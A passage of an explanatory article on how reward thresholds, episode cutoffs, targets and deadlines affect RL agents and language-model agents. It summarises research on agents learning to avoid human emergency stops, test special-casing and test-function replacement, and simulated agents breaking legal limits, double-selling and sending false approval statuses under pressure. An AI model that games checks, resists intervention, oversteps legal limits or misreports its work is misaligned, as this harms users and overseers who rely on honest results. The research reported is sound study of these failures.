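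The same issue arises when a person can stop the agent. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes experiments in which a human expert could trigger an emergency stop. When the researchers treated a stop as a natural ending, the agent learned to avoid stops even with the additional training reward set to zero. Being stopped meant losing all later rewards, and that loss outweighed everything else. The expert intervened less often, but the agent's success rate collapsed.

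The researchers solved this by treating the stop as a cutoff. The episode still ended, but the update included the value of the next state, so the agent no longer lost all its later rewards when it was stopped. The mechanism follows from the update rule, so it could affect other agents whose training ends when a person intervenes.

Collisions are harder to classify. A crashed car may be able to back up and drive on, but designers often end the episode at the crash. *ReBound* (2026), on training cars for agile driving, points out that the value estimate then leaves out everything after the first collision, and proposes a form of bootstrapping that accounts for resets.

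### Stalling, dying and pausing in games

Video games offer many ways to delay an ending or make use of one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behavior by AI systems, many reported by the researchers who saw it. These cases show what can happen, but not how often it does.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers used the game's score as the reward. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

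In StarCraft II, a war game, designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemies had shields that grew back over time. The agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. Winning the battle would have ended these rewards.

Similarly, in a 2021 competition in NetHack, a dungeon exploration game, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels to kill monsters for points instead of trying to complete the game.

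In the Atari game Road Runner, agents learn to die on purpose to gain reward rather than to escape a penalty. *Trial without Error* (2017) explains that losing a life at the right moment sends the agent back to repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the unfamiliar second level. The researchers wanted to prevent such deaths with a program trained to block dangerous actions, but they warned that an agent might find unusual ways of dying that the program failed to recognize.

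An agent can also avoid an ending by pausing the game. One program played old Nintendo games by searching for button presses that increased certain numbers in the game's memory, chosen because they had gone up while a person played. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, paused just before the next piece would have ended the game and never resumed. In Bubble Bobble, it once paused for about a thousand frames until its search found a promising set of moves. Some numbers, such as the position in the music, kept rising during a pause, so the program probably counted pausing as slow progress. This program planned its moves instead of learning them from rewards, but a trained agent would have the same incentive if it received a bonus for every step and could pause.

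Ending rules can also prevent behavior that a designer never considered. In many simulated walking tasks, the episode ends if the robot's body drops below a certain height, which saves computing time. Dharna and colleagues report that when Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for new ways of walking, the simulated humanoid fell over at once and used its hips to glide along, with its feet almost never touching the ground.

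### Effects that last beyond the episode

Most simulated agents start afresh after every episode, but in some setups an agent's behavior affects what it encounters later, even though the designer wants it to ignore that effect. For example, a news recommender may earn reward for predicting which articles people will click. It can earn more by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable, either by changing their interests or by driving some of them away. If training counts only the current prediction, making users more predictable should bring no benefit.

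Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built simple "unit tests" to find which training methods respond to such incentives anyway. In one, based on the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's reward depends on its current and previous actions.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
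| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −½. But the discount factor γ is 0, so the agent should consider only the current reward and defect. Each time step therefore works like a separate episode, and an agent that cooperates gives up reward in one episode to increase it in the next.

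With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Although it compared learners only by their latest reward, large populations with short intervals between replacements often learned to cooperate.

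Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0, and then one starts to defect. It earns ½ at first, so the method copies it. But each defector earns −½ from its second step onward, less than the remaining cooperators earn, so the method then replaces the defectors with copies of cooperators. No learner has to plan ahead, because selection favors learners whose earlier actions left them in a good position.

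Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons for the effect. Selection can favor behavior that increases reward over several steps. It can also favor cooperation because of a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and so tends to have a higher reward. To separate these, they tried a different selection method that maximized total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, which fits the first explanation.

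For the second, they used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, with no population and γ still set to 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. This required special starting conditions, including an artificial memory of defecting and receiving −½, without which the agent always learned to defect. The test shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior, but not that the failure is common in ordinary training.

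They also simulated a news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users came back more or less often depending on what they saw. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those trained this way caused more change than ordinarily trained ones with the same accuracy. The researchers had built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be on a real news site.

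The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner replaces it, so it doesn't benefit from its own sacrifice. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations with very short intervals. It also kept all 30 Q-learning runs from becoming mostly cooperative.

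Swapping had no clear effect on how much the news recommender's users changed under population-based training, and it made ordinary training less effective. As the copies developed different groups of users, a recommender suited to one copy was no longer suited to the next.

Context swapping also discourages agents from saving rewards for later but not from taking them early, because it removes both the benefit of preparing for the future and the penalty for using up future opportunities. If a firm moved its salespeople to new territories every quarter, they would have less reason to hold orders back, because a colleague would collect the commission. They would also have more reason to pull orders forward, because that colleague would have to deal with the missing sales.

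## Training language models with pass-or-fail rewards and length limits

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the correct one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The model usually earns 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise, so the reward has a notch. Training also limits the number of tokens in an answer, so the episode has a cutoff.

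### The value of the last test

Suppose a problem has ten tests. A program that passes nine earns nothing, the same as a program that doesn't run. Passing the tenth test as well earns the whole reward, like making the last sale needed to meet a quota. A model that can't find the error in its program can still get the reward by *special-casing* the test, which means adding a line that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected output.

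*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives an extreme example from a grid-coloring problem. The model's program returned the right number for three particular grid sizes, including 580,986 for a five-by-five grid, and 0 for all other sizes.

A reward equal to the fraction of tests passed removes the notch. If there are ten tests, special-casing the tenth earns only 0.1. But special-casing the first also earns 0.1, whereas under the pass-or-fail rule it would earn nothing on its own. *RefineRL* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the reward is the square of the fraction of tests that a program passes before its first failure.

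| Tests passed | Pass-or-fail | Fraction | Squared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The squared reward favors risk, as an accelerating commission does. A method that passes all ten tests half the time and none otherwise earns 0.5 on average, while one that always passes five earns 0.25. The designer may want the model to take that gamble, since a program that passes only half its tests is often useless.

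A model can learn mostly to earn partial credit if that credit is easy to get. *Agnostics* (2025) describes training a small model to write programs in Lua, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. The 0.2 reward was itself a notch, set at a very easy level. During training, the model's reward from partial credit rose faster than its reward from full solutions. Some of its programs just printed a fixed string such as "0", whatever the problem was.

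*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a precaution against a similar problem. Its agents earn partial credit when their programs print progress messages, such as confirmation that the data has loaded. A separate copy of the model inserts these messages, because an agent in training could otherwise learn to print them without doing the work.

### How eight answers become an update

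Many developers use a training method called *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the method compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. The result is the answer's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r_i is the reward for answer i and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

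If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.73. The next table gives the results for other groups of eight, where p is the share that pass.

| Answers that pass | p(1 − p) | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
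| 2 | 0.19 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.11 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none fail |

When all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The variance of the rewards, p(1 − p), is largest when half the answers pass. In that case, the absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 8, compared with about 5.3 when only one answer passes or only one fails.

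The pattern resembles that of salespeople who do little when they are far below their quota or safely past it. Salespeople who relax sell less that month, whereas the model writes its answers as usual but receives no training signal. If it gets all eight answers right, for example, training leaves it unchanged.

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training system that discards problems where the model's answers all pass or all fail, and keeps sampling until it has enough problems with mixed results. Adding this step raised the model's score on AIME, an American math competition, from 42% to 50%. *VL Norm* (2025) reports that the same step raised the score on an arithmetic puzzle from 84.7% to 91.3%.

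Dividing by the standard deviation also means that partial credit can narrow the gap in reward between programs without making training reinforce the best one any less. Suppose seven programs pass eight of ten tests and the eighth passes nine. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the eighth program's reward is only 0.1 higher than the others', yet its advantage is +2.65, the same as a lone success would get under the pass-or-fail rule. If the program passed the extra test by special-casing it, training would reinforce that just as strongly.

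### Comparing the two rewards directly

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three small models with a pass-or-fail reward and with a reward based on the fraction of tests passed, keeping the other settings the same. In the main comparison, the model solved 40.6% of the test problems on a single attempt after pass-or-fail training and 40.9% after training on the fraction passed. For another model, the figures were 46.4% and 44.2%. With 16 attempts per problem, pass-or-fail training led to more solved problems in all four comparisons, by about 2 percentage points.

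The graded reward sped up early learning under GRPO. The effect was weaker under a similar method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and Li and colleagues suggest that the division explains the difference.

To find out why the early lead didn't last, they examined 392 problems on which every sampled program failed at least one test. They had a language model sort the programs into those that needed only a small fix and those that took a wrong approach, such as fitting the tests or using a method that was too slow. On 57% of the problems, the graded reward encouraged at least one program with a wrong approach and discouraged at least one that needed only a small fix. One brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time.

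Other results count against simple partial credit. *Beyond Binary* (2026) found that rewarding only the raw fraction of tests passed gave worse results than rewarding the final outcome. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies one condition under which partial credit fails. If an answer must meet two requirements and earns 0.5 for each, a model that already meets one much more often than the other may learn only that one. If the model meets each requirement about equally often at the start, partial credit and pass-or-fail rewards both tend to work well.

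These studies measured how well the models solved problems, not how often they cheated. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared cheating under pass-or-fail and partial-credit rewards. Cheating began slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model cheated by replacing the function that ran the tests, which could earn full marks under either reward no matter how few tests the original program passed.

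None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the threshold. A researcher could do so by training the same model separately with each reward and counting the special-cased programs by how many tests each would pass without the special-casing. If the threshold is the cause, special-casing should be most common among programs that would otherwise fail just one test, and this pattern should appear only under the pass-or-fail reward.

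### Answers that run out of tokens

A model may be close to a correct answer when it reaches the token limit. If the unfinished answer scores zero, training makes the reasoning behind it less likely, even if that reasoning was sound. When the limit only saves computing time, this is the familiar mistake of treating a cutoff as a natural ending. GRPO can't correct for it by bootstrapping at the cutoff, because it doesn't estimate the value of an unfinished answer.

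*DAPO* tested two other remedies. Leaving unfinished answers out of the update raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%. A length penalty was then added to the reward, which was 1 for correct answers and −1 for others. The penalty started at 16,384 tokens and grew with length.

| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
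| 20,480 (the limit) | −1.0 | 0 | −2.0 |

With this penalty, a long correct answer still earns more than a short wrong one, and the model gets a signal to be brief before it reaches the limit. The score rose from 38% to 41% when the researchers added it. They made their changes one after another, so each gain may depend on the earlier changes.

*VL Norm* found no benefit from either remedy on its arithmetic puzzle. Leaving out unfinished answers produced the longest answers, probably because the model was no longer penalized for going over the limit but was still penalized for a wrong answer within it. The graded penalty produced the shortest answers, which left the model less room to explore. So the best way to handle unfinished answers may depend on whether the task needs long reasoning.

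### Training to a length or a time

A developer can also tell the model its limit and train it to plan accordingly, which makes it a time-aware agent. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction to each math problem to think for a certain number of tokens, between 100 and 4,000. In the first version, the reward was

$$R = C - 0.0003\,|n^* - n|$$

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n* is the requested length and n is the actual length. A correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too long or too short earns 0.7.

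A second version treats the requested length as a maximum. Shorter correct answers earn more, and the reward falls gradually as an answer goes over the limit. Aggarwal and Welleck explain that a hard limit would stop GRPO from learning. If all eight answers were too long, they would all earn zero, and the method would have no differences in reward to learn from.

The average length on math problems was within about 3% of the requested length. Individual answers were typically off by about 18%, with some too long and others too short. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the average was off by 20% to 40%. Compared with a similar model without length instructions, the model trained to an exact length was about 1% less accurate, and the version with a maximum was equally accurate. Both did far better at short lengths than a method that cuts the reasoning off.

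Shorter limits also changed how the model reasoned. Words associated with checking and correcting its work appeared about half as often in answers of 512 tokens as in answers of 4,096. A tight limit may therefore reduce checking as well as repetition.

The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a larger reasoning model with the same two rewards and limits of up to 16,384 tokens. But tokens are a poor measure of time when a model uses other software, because it may write a short command and then wait minutes for the result.

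Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, therefore set limits in seconds and gave the model a tool to check how much time had passed. Their reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if late} \\ f & \text{if on time but wrong} \\ f + r + \lambda \sin\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right) & \text{if on time and correct} \end{cases}$$

where f is a fixed reward for finishing on time in the right format, r is the reward for a correct answer, t is the time used and T is the limit. The last term, weighted by λ, is a bonus for using more of the time. At half the limit the model gets 71% of this bonus, and at 90% of the limit it gets 99%.

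The bonus rises more slowly near the deadline, so small differences in timing matter little there. The deadline itself is a steep notch, because a correct answer earns the most at the last permitted moment and nothing just after it. The formula would also reward a model for finishing early and then waiting. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports this kind of waiting in 14 of 158 reviewed runs of another model, but does not link it to any such bonus.

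To test the training, Ma and colleagues gave models 75% of the time they had originally taken on each problem. The next table shows the percentage of answers the models finished in time on AIME and two other sets of problems, GPQA (science) and MATH.

| Training | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation of timed examples | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Imitation, then ordinary GRPO | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
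| Imitation, then GRPO with the time reward | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Imitating examples accounted for most of the improvement. The time reward added another 6.6 percentage points on AIME, or two questions in a set of 30, and nothing on MATH. But ordinary GRPO, whose reward didn't depend on time, undid much of what the model had learned from the examples. A model that has learned to finish on time can evidently stop doing so if further training doesn't reward it.

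### When reward hacking takes over

A model that rarely cheats at first may cheat most of the time after more training. Deng and colleagues studied when this happens in 325 training runs, which covered 33 combinations of settings. They trained two small models on programming problems with one of two loopholes. In most runs, the model could replace the function that tested its code. In the others, it could earn full marks by passing only the examples shown in the problem. The prompt for those problems asked for the "most minimalist" code, which may have encouraged shortcuts.

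Programs received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the weaker check available through the loophole. The researchers defined the *onset* of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled programs were hacks.

A model that cheated more before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Increasing the number of answers per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 could make onset earlier. Training can reinforce a hack once it appears, and a larger group of answers is more likely to include one. If 1% of answers contain a hack, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of including at least one, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance.

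Starting with easy problems also led to earlier hacking than many other problem orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems at the end, where honest solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. This could happen because a cheating program's advantage shrinks when honest programs also succeed. If one of eight programs earns full marks by cheating and the other seven fail, its advantage is +2.65. If three honest programs also succeed, all four get +1.

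The researchers then built a simulator that predicts onset from a few runs that need less compute. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onset for the larger one under eight combinations of settings. Its average error was 11%. Predictions based on five real runs with the same settings were off by 24%, which shows how much onset varies by chance. They also used the simulator to choose four new orders for the problems. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, so the model trained for almost twice as long before hacking took over. It also solved slightly more problems honestly before onset.

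These results show that hacking depends on more than the reward. All the runs used the same reward formula, so we can't tell from them how much the notch contributes.

### Exploits after reasoning training

Habits from training may also appear in tasks a model hasn't seen before. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models. In each pair, developers made the later model by training the earlier one further in reasoning, including with reinforcement learning on math and programming problems. The paper tests both models in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want.

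In two of these settings, one of the tests for a programming problem expected a wrong answer. The model had three attempts, saw the test results after each, and could decline to submit any code. A correct program would fail the faulty test, so a model that passed every test had written its code to produce the wrong answer. This is similar to the case of the tenth test, except that honest work could never pass the faulty test.

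The later model exploited its task more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The smallest rise was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models.

Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to exploit them. Developers may also have used different data and rewards for each pair, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pass-or-fail scoring from that of the rest of the training.

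The researchers also varied how much six other models reasoned before acting, without retraining them. All six exploited their tasks more often at the high reasoning level than at the low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to fewer exploits.

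## Language-model agents given targets, deadlines and budgets

A target in a prompt doesn't change the model, so researchers can run the same language model on the same task with an easier target, a harder target or more time, and compare what it does.

### Targets that rise out of reach

Many firms raise their targets every quarter or every year. Ling, Han and Wang (2026) imitated this in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, in which eight language models ran simulated businesses for 30 periods, with memory of earlier periods. The target became harder after period 10 and again after period 20. In matching control runs, it stayed at its initial level.

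In one business, the model managed a fund with a target return and a legal limit on how much it could put into a single risky asset. In another, it had a target for labor costs and set wages in a city where the minimum wage was 2,320 yuan a month. The table gives the percentage of decisions that broke each rule.

| Model | Fund, periods 11–20 | Fund, periods 21–30 | Wages, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
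| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 97 | 67 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 93 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90 | 77 | 70 |
| GLM-5 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20 | 45 | 0 |

No model broke the fund rule before period 11 or the wage rule before period 21, and none broke either rule in the control runs, so the harder targets caused the violations.

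In both businesses, the violations began once no lawful decision could meet the target. The last wage target, for example, was 2,200 yuan, below the minimum wage. Within one ten-period phase, seven of the eight models went from never breaking the fund rule to breaking it in at least 90% of their decisions.

The schedule of targets partly explains that jump, which looks like a threshold effect. The target rose in a single large step past what the models could lawfully achieve, then stayed there for the next ten periods. The experiment doesn't show what the models would do if the target rose by 1% each period, or whether they would behave differently when just short of a target than when far below it.

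Steenburgh's salesperson gives up once she can no longer earn her bonus, but most of these agents kept going and broke the rule. They could also decline to act, but Ling and colleagues excluded those cases from the percentages.

Impossible targets led models to break some rules but not others. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the fund rule almost every time but never paid less than the minimum wage. In a third business, which had a legal ceiling on prices, the rising targets didn't increase violations for any model.

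Ling and colleagues also tested the models on single decisions, with no memory of earlier ones. When given only a target return, GPT-5.4-mini broke the fund rule in 92% of its decisions and Qwen2.5-7B in 94%. When the user asked for a purchase above the limit, none of the eight models made one. The wage cases showed the opposite pattern. The models set illegal wages in 0% to 25% of decisions when given only a cost target, and in 44% to 100% when asked directly to do so. A test that relies on direct requests would therefore miss some of the violations that targets cause.

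### Sales targets in a simulated market

Agents may also break promises in order to reach a target, even when they could meet it honestly. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online second-hand market in which 100 agents bought, sold and bargained. After 30 simulated days, the researchers copied the market and had a different model take over the same 20 traders in each copy for another week. They tested five models in copies of three such markets.

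In some copies, the 20 traders kept their ordinary instructions, which told them to list only items they owned and describe them truthfully. In others, they also had to sell at least three items within five days and buy at least two within three days, with a payment deadline and a price limit for each purchase.

| All five models together | Ordinary instructions | Targets and deadlines added |
|---|---|---|
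| Deals agreed | 1,457 | 1,921 |
| Attempts to promise one item to several buyers | 71 | 107 |
| Such attempts per 1,000 deals | 49 | 56 |
| Double promises carried through | 58 | 95 |
| Traders who met both targets | 7% | 12% |

Attempts to promise an item twice rose for every model, by 51% overall. Most of the increase came from extra trading, since the number of deals rose by 32% and attempts per deal rose by about 14%.

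Some sellers may have promised the same item to two buyers out of carelessness. The market didn't reserve an item when its seller accepted an offer, so a seller in a hurry could forget an earlier buyer. Wang and colleagues also introduced the targets and deadlines together, so the results show the effects that general pressure to trade can have but can't separate the effect of targets from that of deadlines.

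In a third set of copies, Wang and colleagues told the 20 traders to get money out of the others, for example by selling goods they didn't own or overstating an item's condition. These traders tried to promise an item twice 116 times, only slightly more than the 107 attempts by traders with sales targets. The instruction had a much larger effect on the kinds of cheating it named. The share of the traders' agreed sales that went through with an unavailable item (including items promised twice) or an overstated condition rose from 15% under ordinary instructions to 33%.

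### One sentence about priorities

A target can also make it unclear which instruction matters most. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In the prompt, they told the model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but added that the task would count as accepted when all the tests passed. A program that followed the specification would therefore pass only four tests and miss the target.

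Two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. The other five models cheated in 65% to 100% of their attempts. Most often they changed their own program to satisfy the faulty test, and two of them sometimes edited the test file. In 97% of the cheating attempts, the model identified the conflict in its reasoning, but only 30% of its reports clearly explained the conflict to the user.

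Ozer and Nti then told the models in the prompt that if a test contradicted the specification, they should follow the specification, leave the test failing and explain the problem, and that this outcome was acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts with this instruction. In the matching attempts without it, the five models that cheated had done so 88% of the time.

The researchers added this comparison after the main experiment, but a drop from 88% to zero is too large to be due to chance. It suggests that the models had been guessing which instruction should take priority, and that five of them had chosen the measured one. The added sentence also lowered the stakes, because a program could now fail one test without failing the task. A similar sentence might have stopped the violations in Ling and colleagues' simulated businesses, where the sample wage prompt includes the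 minimum wage but no instruction for what to do if it conflicts with the cost target.

The effect of pressure was less clear. Some prompts included a statement that the model had failed repeatedly, and others included a threat to shut it down. Among the three models that cheated in the main experiment, the cheating rate rose from 68% to 86% with the statement about failure, but was 67% with the shutdown threat. The planned analysis combined the two kinds of pressure, and their combined effect was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses.

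Ozer and Nti also measured how models weigh money now against money later, which is relevant to pulling results forward. They used a questionnaire designed for people, with choices such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. In a new conversation, telling a model it was under pressure raised its estimated discount rate 2.8-fold. When the same sentence came after the model had already answered the questions once, the rate rose 12.6-fold.

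The model received no money in either case. Ozer and Nti suggest that it treated the repeated question as a request for a different answer. The same problem can affect experiments that put a deadline in the prompt, where a model may act rushed because the prompt seems to call for it.

### Pressure and deadlines in simulated offices

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied teams of agents doing office work, using ten models for each task. In one task, a customer contacted five service agents in turn and asked each for compensation. An agent could pay up to $20 without approval. The company handbook capped compensation at $40 per customer per quarter, but the software did not enforce the cap.

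Under mild pressure, the agents made payments that were each permitted but together exceeded the cap in 21 of 30 runs. Under strong pressure, which added tougher instructions, warnings from managers and a dashboard showing consequences, they did so in 26 of 30. The average total paid to a customer rose from $63 to $72, and the agents checked the payment history less often.

Many of the agents seem to have overlooked the cap. Of the 48 runs that exceeded it, only one contained an explicit acknowledgment of the cap, and the agent that exceeded it had searched for the policy in only 12.5%. Even the mild condition discouraged checking, because looking at the payment history took six simulated minutes and the targets allowed six to ten minutes per customer. The comparison therefore shows that increasing the general pressure made an already common failure somewhat more common.

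Another task provides better evidence of a deadline effect. An agent had to choose one of three reviewers for a contract. Only the legal reviewer could look up the company's policies, but that reviewer estimated the work would take several days. With a 12-hour deadline, the agent chose someone else in 23 of 30 runs. When the researchers removed the time pressure from the agent's instructions, it chose someone else in only 6 of 30, and the chosen reviewer found the contract's most serious flaw more often.

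A reviewer who needs several days can't meet a 12-hour deadline, so a human manager might make the same choice. The harm comes from a deadline too short for the work, rather than from gaming in the usual sense.

The third task was set at the end of a quarter. A finance manager had said an 18% customer discount seemed reasonable, but the committee that could approve it had never seen the request. As the agents passed this information along, they sometimes ended up claiming that the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

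| Time to the end of the quarter | Emails with a false status | Correct emails | Emails not sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| 120 days | 5 | 8 | 17 |

Fewer false emails reached the customer when the agents had more time, mostly because the agents sent fewer emails. With 18 days left in the quarter, 43% of the emails they sent gave a false status, compared with 38% with 120 days left. So a nearby quarter-end made the agents more likely to send an email, but there is little sign that it made them less accurate. The version with more time also removed urgent language from the meeting record, so the date may not explain the whole difference.

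### Close to a target or far below it

The most informative comparisons among salespeople are between people at different distances from their quota. None of these experiments with agents makes that comparison, because the researchers varied the size of the target or the strength of the pressure, but not the agent's progress toward a fixed target.

A few of the tasks come close. One of Ling and colleagues' examples is a financial adviser who is 12% behind a sales target, with riskier products counting double toward it. In cases of this type where nobody asked for a violation, seven of the eight models never recommended a product that was too risky for the client. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, did so in 19% of its decisions. This suggests that being behind a target isn't enough to make most models break this rule, but Ling and colleagues don't compare this adviser with one who is 1% behind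 or already past the target.

The compensation task contains a notch, since a payment above a set amount, between $10 and $15 depending on the problem, raised the customer's satisfaction score by two points. Paying nothing lowered it by one. The $20 approval limit is another threshold. Dividing the average total by the average number of agents who paid gives about $17 each under mild pressure and $18 under strong pressure. Payments just below the limit would be expected if agents wanted to pay generously without asking permission. But these averages don't show whether payments bunched there, and Ma and colleagues didn't run the task without the notch.

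Models may falsify reports more readily than they break sales rules. In one of Ling and colleagues' cases about investment returns, a client mentions a competitor's higher figure, and the adviser must decide whether to match it or give the true return. When nobody asked for a false figure in the investment-return cases, the models falsified information in 31% to 71% of their decisions. When the user asked for one, seven models did so in 2% of decisions or fewer. The pressure to alter the report was general, since the prompts didn't tie a reward to any particular figure.

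A direct test of quotas would give an agent the same customers on the last day of a quarter but vary its sales so far, for example 40, 98 or 100 toward a bonus at 100. The researchers would repeat each version with a linear commission instead of the bonus. If the agent offered larger discounts or made more double promises only at 98, and only when there was a bonus, the threshold would be the likely cause. The same design could test how an agent handles a company report just short of a profit, or a statistical result just short of the usual cutoff for significance.

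A positive result might only reflect what the model had learned from written accounts of salespeople. Renaming the task or using unfamiliar units could reduce this problem but wouldn't remove it.

### Negotiating against the clock

Human negotiators tend to make concessions and reach agreements as a deadline approaches. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tests whether language models do the same. Pairs of agents negotiated a job offer covering salary, vacation and other terms. They had four, five or six minutes, and each message used up the time it would take to say aloud.

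When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the time limit only at the start, it reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, or 4%. When they also showed the remaining seconds at every turn, it reached a deal in 97 of 300, or 32%. Agents with a countdown reached more deals because they accepted offers more readily; the offers were about equally good in both conditions.

When the limit was five to nine turns in total, the model reached a deal at least 98% of the time. But a limit in turns is easier to follow than a limit in seconds, which requires the agent to estimate how long each message takes instead of just counting messages.

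Agents reached even more deals with a general reminder than with the countdown. Each message included a note, without the time remaining, that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. Urging GPT-5.1 to settle therefore seems to have helped more than giving it exact information about the time.

In later tests, Sehgal and colleagues compared other ways of making agents aware of time. The next table shows how many percentage points each added to the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. The countdown has two figures because the researchers repeated it alongside each of the other methods.

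| Model | Reminder of the original limit | Instruction to estimate the time left | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7 | +12 | +28 and +27 |
| GPT-5.1 | +4 | +34 | +21 and +22 |
| GPT-5-mini | −3 | −2 | +9 and +19 |

Only the countdown clearly helped all three models. Asking the model to estimate the time worked best for GPT-5.1 but didn't help GPT-5-mini. Several other models rarely reached a deal under any condition, so the effect on them couldn't be measured well. Some spent so much time reasoning that they could send only a few messages.

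These are deadline effects, and most of them are useful. Unlike a trained time-aware agent, a prompted model can read how much time is left without being able to adjust its plans accordingly. If it doesn't rush at the end of a period, it may simply have failed to track the time, so this isn't evidence that it would not game a deadline.

### Worry about running out of room

A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. An agent on a long task can run out of room, and it may stop early to avoid this. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) credits Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, with naming this behavior *context anxiety*. Cognition saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish tasks early when the model seemed to believe it was near its limit. Anthropic, which makes the model, saw the same behavior but found it had disappeared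 in Claude Opus 4.5.

Igbinedion and colleagues measured context anxiety with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks need 4,095. All the puzzles fitted within the limits of the six models they tested. Other language models then searched each model's reasoning for statements that the task was too long to complete.

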